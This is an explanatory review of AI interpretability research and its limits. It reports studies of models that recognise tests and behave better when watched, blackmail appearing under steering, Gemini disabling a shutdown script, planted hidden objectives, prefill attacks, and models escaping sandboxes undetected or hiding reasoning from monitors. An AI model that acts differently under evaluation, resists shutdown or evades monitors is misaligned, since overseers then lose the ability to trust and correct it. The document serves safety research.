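4. Count how often the model mentions a test and how often it misbehaves.

In symbols, with s for the strength of the edit:

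steered activation = activation − s × (activation on test prompt − activation on real prompt)

The best vector raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8%. Tim Hua, who has run similar experiments on models trained to act differently in tests, notes that steering increased Sonnet 4.5's misaligned responses only some of the time.

The rise has at least two possible explanations. The edit may have removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so that it behaved as it would in ordinary use. But Nanda and colleagues point out that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case the edit would have caused behaviour that Sonnet 4.5 would never have shown otherwise. They don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check.

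Nanda and colleagues report that several other steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail. This helps a little, because it shows that an edit strong enough to stop these remarks does not automatically produce bad behaviour. But if the blackmail appeared because the model no longer suspected a test, every vector that removed the suspicion should have produced it. Perhaps some vectors stopped only the remarks, or the vectors that led to blackmail did so for another reason.

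A stricter control would be a vector of the same size, built from two prompts that differ in something unrelated to tests. Eftekharizadeh's experiments with shuffled labels showed that a random direction would not be enough. Researchers also have to avoid picking whichever vector produces the most misbehaviour, since that would inflate the rate regardless of the cause. Nanda and colleagues advise choosing vectors only by how well they suppress awareness of the test.

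Anthropic also looked for evidence that did not depend on steering. The system card for Sonnet 4.5, a safety report on the model, describes using the same features to predict which responses would be misaligned. The predictions were better than chance even among responses that never mentioned a test, but the features explained only a small fraction of the variation. This result is weak, but it can't be a side effect of steering.

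Nanda and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as "deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass". Anthropic more cautiously says that it does not yet understand the mechanism, and that the results can be explained without strategic deception because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The results of the steering experiment are consistent with both accounts.

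The experiment also doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better only because it recognised the tests. In all of Anthropic's attempts to suppress evaluation awareness, the model still behaved about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that its behaviour improved even in situations that could equally well occur in ordinary use, where it had no way to recognise a test. However, Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible for the low rates of deception it measured (Fortune, 2025).

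The evidence supports only the claim that activations along certain directions lowered the measured rate of misalignment in these scenarios. That gave the developers enough reason not to trust the 0% result. The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's 2026 system card reports that this model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

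### Edits that test a hypothesis

A useful edit to a model is better evidence for a mechanism if researchers did not find the edit by searching for its effect. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts. They came across some features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about, and others only for unfamiliar ones. Steering with these features made a model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in response to easy questions.

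Nanda and colleagues, some of whom supervised the project, acknowledge that many methods can find a vector that changes how often a model outputs "I don't know". They find this case more convincing because the search that found the features did not involve refusals. If the features were unrelated to the model's knowledge, their effect on refusals would be a strange coincidence.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin used a practical test to study what a model learns from training to reason step by step. They measured how much a reasoning model's predictions differed at each token from those of the base model it came from. The big differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. If the base model took over after "Wait", it was fairly good at finding the mistake itself.

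Venhoff and Arcuschin suspected that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to do so. They had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. At each signal, they used a steering vector to make the base model backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. If training had mainly taught new reasoning skills, the hybrid should have gained little. The result is good evidence about what training changed, but it doesn't show how the reasoning model recognises when to backtrack.

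### Solving the problem without looking inside

Some practical problems don't require access to a model's internals. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. In their setup, the model solves a series of maths problems and learns that asking for the next one will lead to a shutdown before it has finished the series. It can prevent the shutdown by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even after the instruction "please let us shut you down".

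The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. If the model had instead been resisting in order to preserve itself, it is not obvious why this clarification would have worked.

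This claim to understand the reason for a behaviour is backed by a successful test, but it doesn't involve activations or circuits. Before crediting a success to knowledge of a model's internals, researchers should therefore check whether reading the model's reasoning and rewording the prompt would have worked too. The claim also holds only for the model studied. The organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

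### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another group tries to find it. Because the first group planted the objective, it knows the right answer, which nobody does for an ordinary model.

Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known example in 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when users would not want it. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

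The game shows that an audit can find a planted objective, but it doesn't show that looking inside the network was responsible for the success, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. Nanda and colleagues point out that a small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents about the objective, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. They doubt that such a search would work for a goal that a model had developed by itself, though they still regard the study as valuable.

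A 2026 benchmark removes this shortcut. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents carry out the whole investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with a natural language autoencoder outperformed the baselines and sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, though most of their attempts failed.

The improvement is evidence that the readings contain useful information, but not that each statement in them is true. An auditor can follow up ten leads, discard nine false ones and still find the hidden goal. Some of the information may have come from the verbalizer's own weights instead of the activations.

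Nanda and colleagues report that a simple method, the prefill attack, was the most effective way to extract secret knowledge from models. In a prefill attack, someone writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would provide an interpretable description of any activation. The team measured progress by how well an autoencoder preserved the model's performance for a given number of active features, and it found designs that improved this measure. Perfect reconstruction would have been an obvious success, but nobody could say how small the error had to be before the features were useful for a particular purpose.

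The team learned more from a prediction about probes. An ordinary linear probe uses all the numbers in an activation, so it can pick up accidental clues. For example, a probe for harmful requests might rely on length if the harmful requests in its training set tend to be short. A sparse probe uses only a few autoencoder features. If one of these represents harm, the probe should keep working on new kinds of text. The team therefore predicted that sparse probes would do better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

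| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept in unfamiliar data | Mostly no better than ordinary probes |
| Making a model forget something | Poorly |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | No better than a vector from one pair of prompts |
| Detecting personal information | Better in one study, but worse on English text alone |
| Finding unexpected things inside a model | Well, as with the features for familiar people and things |

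The result for Sonnet 4.5 surprised Nanda and colleagues, who say that in 2024 they would have expected sparse autoencoders to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. In the talk, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening in a model, but that probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority because it thought they were not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

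These losses count against the claim that the features researchers have found so far include what a reliable detector needs. They do not show that models have no features. An autoencoder leaves out part of every activation, and larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones missed, so a sparse probe may lose only because the information it needs is in the part the autoencoder left out.

### The pragmatic turn

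In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now tries to solve problems that matter for making powerful AI safe, and judges its progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently in tests, a proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

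According to the team, success on a good proxy task should make researchers more confident that they have progressed towards the larger goal. A poor proxy can easily mislead them. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every lie that a model plans without saying so. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first and limiting free exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that can confirm the findings.

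The team gives several reasons for doubting that complete reverse-engineering will succeed soon. Sparse autoencoders still make large errors, with no sign that these will disappear. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts can compensate, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit. Current models also work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to explain. The team accepts that more ambitious research might still work with enough time, and does not want it to stop.

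Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. Its main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research into how models think and generalise.

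One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the causes, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

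Anthropic's reasons for its shift concern urgency and would apply even if complete reverse-engineering were certain to succeed in 20 years, so the shift is only weak evidence that complete reverse-engineering is impossible. The reasons from Google DeepMind's team bear more directly on whether it is possible, though they describe the methods available in 2025. Some researchers remain optimistic, including those at Goodfire who think most neurons have one main function.

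### Whether scores displace understanding

Critics fear that usefulness will become the only standard. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh compares this to a game with two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for improving a chosen measure. Interpretability research takes more resources because it uses a model's internals, but it has to beat baselines that don't need those extra resources. The projects that survive will then be those that improved the measure, even if nobody learned anything about the model from them.

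The main example is the natural language autoencoder, because its readings can be false and nobody can trace a statement in them to a particular part of an activation. yogesh concludes that such a method could fail both at understanding models and at improving the measure, and that researchers should commit to one of these goals.

Nanda and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model is being deceptive can try to find the smallest change to the prompt that will stop the deception. Those who think a single direction controls refusal can predict that removing that direction will make the model comply with harmful requests.

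Doing well on tests like these requires correct claims about causes, but may not require detailed ones. An auditor can find a hidden goal without learning how the network represents it or acts on it. The criticism is fair when people treat a better audit score as evidence for a mechanism. But researchers can use more than one measure. The hybrid reasoning model recovered much of the reasoning model's performance, and building it also tested a claim about what training had changed. Researchers could report the performance gain and the result of that test separately.

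### Whether usefulness can guide basic science

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on the Google DeepMind post. He argued that people who choose research for its expected impact are less likely to make important discoveries, because nobody can foresee what those discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them.

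The post concedes that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its authors think too many already do, because researchers enjoy that kind of work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. None of these arguments settles how many people should do each kind of research. Newton and Darwin are famous because their ideas worked, and nobody has counted the open-ended projects that led nowhere.

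Ambitious research can also have clear tests of success, such as ARC's AlgZoo challenge. ARC's larger hope, Winer writes on its blog, is to use mechanistic estimates in training, adjusting a model until its estimated chance of catastrophic failure falls. This could work even if nobody had ever seen the model fail. However, Nanda and colleagues hold research on very small networks to a higher standard, because its results may depend on quirks that larger models don't share.

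Later in the discussion, Ngo distinguished engineering from science by what people know beforehand. Engineering might prevent a disaster, but people would be relying partly on luck. If a scientific approach worked, they would have known in advance that it would. Steering a model against evaluation awareness is engineering in this sense. It gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a perfect score, but nobody knows how the edit changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, so its success is only limited evidence that the same edit would work on a later model.

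## What remains unexplained and which claims that rules out

Every explanation of a language model leaves part of its computation unexplained, and how much this matters depends on the claim. Someone can claim that an edit changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in a test while knowing little about the rest of the network, but they would need to know a great deal about it to claim that nothing in the network would ever lead the model to blackmail a real user.

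Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. An explanation must leave out almost nothing to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs, but it can have large gaps and still serve a practical goal if the gaps don't affect that goal.

### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

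Reconstruction error is the share of the variation in a model's activations that an explanation fails to reproduce. It is 20 to 40% for the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic described in 2026. An error in a part of the activation that later layers ignore counts as much toward this figure as an equally large error in a part that determines the answer.

Added loss reflects how much the parts an explanation misses matter to the model's predictions. Researchers replace the model's activations with the explanation's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model predicts text. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. A seemingly small rise in loss can represent a large drop in ability. For example, if loss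 followed a scaling law with an exponent of −0.05, a tenfold cut in computation would raise the reducible part of the loss by only 12%.

A third measure is the share of prompts for which researchers get a satisfying explanation. In 2025, Anthropic put this share at about a quarter for attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt.

| Measure | Result | What it omits |
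|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 20–40% of variance, for natural language autoencoders (2026) | Which errors affect the output, and whether the text is true |
| Added loss, with features in place of activations | Equivalent to about a tenth of the training computation, for GPT-4 (2024) | Which abilities the model lost, and the errors from explaining every layer at once |
| Added loss, with only the strongest neuron activations kept | 2.9%, for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | Whether anyone can explain the neurons that remain |
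| Prompts with a satisfying attribution graph | About 25%, for Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Prompts that nobody tried, and the details that researchers prune from each graph |

Nobody can combine these results into a single percentage for how much of a model people understand, because they come from different models and have different denominators (variance, loss and prompts). The most impressive-looking result, the 2.9%, comes from running the network on its own real activations instead of on an explanation of them.

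### How a small remainder can hide a rare behaviour

All of these measures are averages, so they give little weight to anything rare. Suppose the average squared distance of a model's activations from their mean is 100, and one feature is active on only one token in 10,000, where it adds a vector of length 5. The feature contributes about 25 / 10,000, or 0.0025, to that average of 100. An autoencoder that missed it completely could still explain 99.997% of the variance, even if the feature made the model give dangerous advice.

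Added loss has the same weakness, since even the 2.9% rise for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could come from large errors on a few tokens.

Researchers can reduce the problem by looking for inputs where an explanation has the largest error. In the small story-writing model, the error from interacting features was unusually large at the planted trigger, so a large error in an unexpected place is a useful lead. But the search only works if it includes an input that sets off the behaviour, and researchers who already knew of one could just run the model on it.

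### Claims that nothing in the model does something

A positive claim, such as "these heads raise the score of the right name", attributes an effect to something in the model. One well-controlled experiment can support it, and discoveries about the rest of the network seldom overturn it. Finding the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small enlarged the known circuit, but the original name movers still copied names.

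A negative claim says that nothing in the model does a certain thing. The argument that it requires nearly complete coverage goes like this:

1. "Nothing in this model does X" is false if any part of the model does X on any input the claim covers.
2. Researchers have explained some parts of the model on some inputs.
3. Unless there is a reason why X would have to show up there, X could be in the parts or inputs they haven't explained.
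4. The claim is therefore justified only if the remainder is too small to contain X, or if other evidence rules X out.

Even a very small unexplained part of a model can contain a behaviour. A ROME edit can change a fact in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, using two lists of 1,600 and 6,400 numbers, or 8,000 in total. If an explanation left out a set of numbers only 0.01% the size of the model's weight count, it would leave out 150,000, enough to describe 18 such edits. Some behaviours may need many more numbers than a changed fact does, but nobody knows how many a hidden aim would need.

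AI companies already make negative claims about their models. One heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reads "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report argues for this claim from experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models had, and an assessment of the models themselves. The report does not need a complete explanation of the network, because it claims only that such misalignment is very unlikely.

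An argument of this kind is strong if its parts would fail for different reasons. Suppose a badly misaligned model would still look reassuring on each of the four counts one time in five. If the four were independent, it would look reassuring on all of them one time in 625. But if a single ability, such as recognising tests, could make it look reassuring on all four, the figure could be as high as one in five. Anthropic itself acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

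Claims about what a model can't do have the same structure. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (summarized in METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. These results put a lower limit on its capabilities, but METR could not set an upper limit from these tasks alone. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because progress seemed to be following the existing trend.

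### Whether a targeted monitor is enough

The most serious objection to this argument is that people usually need to know only that X won't cause harm, not that nothing in a model could do X. A smoke alarm works without a list of everything in the building that could catch fire, because nearly all fires produce smoke. Likewise, a developer who wants to stop a model from sending private files to a stranger could monitor every outgoing message and ignore the rest of the network.

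The monitor replaces the negative claim with a weaker one:

rate of undetected harm = rate of attempts × share of attempts the monitor misses

If a model attempted the harm once in 100,000 uses and the monitor caught 99% of attempts, one use in 10 million would lead to undetected harm. Developers can measure the monitor's catch rate without explaining any of the model's neurons, by telling a model to attempt the harm and counting how many attempts the monitor misses.

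The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a test like this. It asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of attempts, and a newer model that AISI calls Derwent, without naming its developer, did so in 32%.

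The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Counting those, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs. All the Mythos 5.2 figures come from a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result measures how well one monitor detected escapes when tested this way, and it doesn't show how often a released model would try to escape.

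Monitors work best when the harm is recognisable and has to pass through a point that people can watch. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists what monitors may have to detect, including mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. People can list which actions are unauthorised, but a bad strategy can consist entirely of permitted actions, such as a series of slightly worse research suggestions, so a monitor may have nothing to recognise. The primer adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

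The objection therefore holds for many practical decisions. A hospital, for example, can check every dose a model recommends without knowing how the model chose it. But the monitor is evidence only about the harm it was built to catch, and only for attempts like those it was tested on, so it is not evidence that the model has no hidden aims.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Developers can also support a negative claim by testing the model many times and finding no failures. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the probability of 10,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run becomes so unlikely that it would happen only one time in 20:

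(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000

The higher the failure rate, the less likely the tests are to finish without a failure. The true rate could be far below the upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or zero, but the tests alone can't establish that. At the upper bound, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. A developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion.

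The calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose that 1% of real uses are of a kind the tests never included, such as conversations in a rare language or attacks by experts. The tests put no limit on the failure rate for those uses, so all of those uses could fail. The overall bound is then about 1.03%, or 10.3 million failures in a billion uses. Another million tests of the same kind would hardly lower it.

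The gap between tests and real use is harder to close when a model can tell them apart, because it may behave differently in any test, however many are run. METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 warned that this awareness might weaken the results of alignment tests (METR, 2026). Experts interviewed for Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight* (2026) disagreed about whether honeypots, tests that tempt a model to misbehave while it thinks nobody is watching, are still informative. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that it is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests.

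A sample can easily miss real failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have missed all three about 80% of the time.

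The search had also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The claim of "no others as severe" is only as reliable as the scan behind it. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four one time in 20. These four are also an easier test than unknown incidents, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the wider search. Planting new incidents of different kinds in the transcripts would give a better estimate of how many the scan misses.

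### Why findings expire

A circuit is specific to one set of weights, so it may change when a developer trains a new version of the model. Even retraining the same small model from a different random seed changed how many attention heads it needed to pick the right name. Researchers can usually apply the same method to the new version, but until they do, the old result is only a hypothesis about the new model.

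A finding can also stop being true of the same model when the text gets longer. Suppose an attention head gives one important token 100 times as much weight as each of the others. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the important one gets 100 / 119, or 84%, of the attention. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, with the same ratio, it gets 0.1%. Models may learn to compensate, but an experiment on short prompts can't show whether they do.

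Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, add two difficulties. The web pages, files and error messages that an agent reads depend on what it did earlier, so the agent partly determines its own input distribution. Small risks also accumulate. If failures at different steps were independent, a bound of 3 failures in 10,000 steps would still allow at least one failure in 26% of tasks with 1,000 steps.

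### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Many of the explanations that researchers trust most come from a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Google DeepMind's team used it to work out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. Written reasoning may be an incomplete record of a model's computation, but as long as a model has to write to solve hard problems, some of the important steps are likely to be in the text.

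That condition is getting weaker. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working, and 凤凰网 reports the results as the time a strong competition student would need. No earlier model had solved problems that take such a student more than about six minutes, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes. A model could now leave no written trace of a plan that would take a person half an hour to work out, though the times are estimates of difficulty and maths problems may not be typical of the reasoning that matters for safety.

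Models have also become better at leaving things out of their reasoning on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over their reasoning and treated this as reassuring. By December, AISI found that recent models could omit specified content more reliably than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models in these tests were explicitly told to omit content, so the results don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

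AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

The cause seems to be partly general progress. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI, found that models reason more without writing when their first stage of training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI considers these abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become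 more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence that unwritten reasoning is linked to better text prediction, and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be as capable and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning contains information about its answer. This improved monitoring in all three of their models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to hide things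 from a monitor.

The training does not reward the model based on a monitor's verdicts, so it does not directly teach the model to fool a monitor. However, reasoning can contain a lot of information about an answer and still omit the motive for it. A model that wrote out every step of a faulty calculation without saying that the fault was deliberate would score well on this measure. The results show that the decline is not inevitable, but not whether the method would work on a frontier model that had something to hide.

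### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August risk report concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's assessment of that conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training.

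They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These judgements are consistent, because limited capability can justify a claim of low risk without any evidence about a model's aims. But that justification holds only while the capability stays limited. In June, METR could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its own tasks, and AISI's December figures are already for a successor. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even for the next few months, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control.

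Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none of them affected the conclusions.

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. The October review did not benefit from this. With such access, evaluators could check how often the company's monitors miss planted attempts, or whether its tests resemble real use, but they still could not search the parts of the network that nobody can explain.
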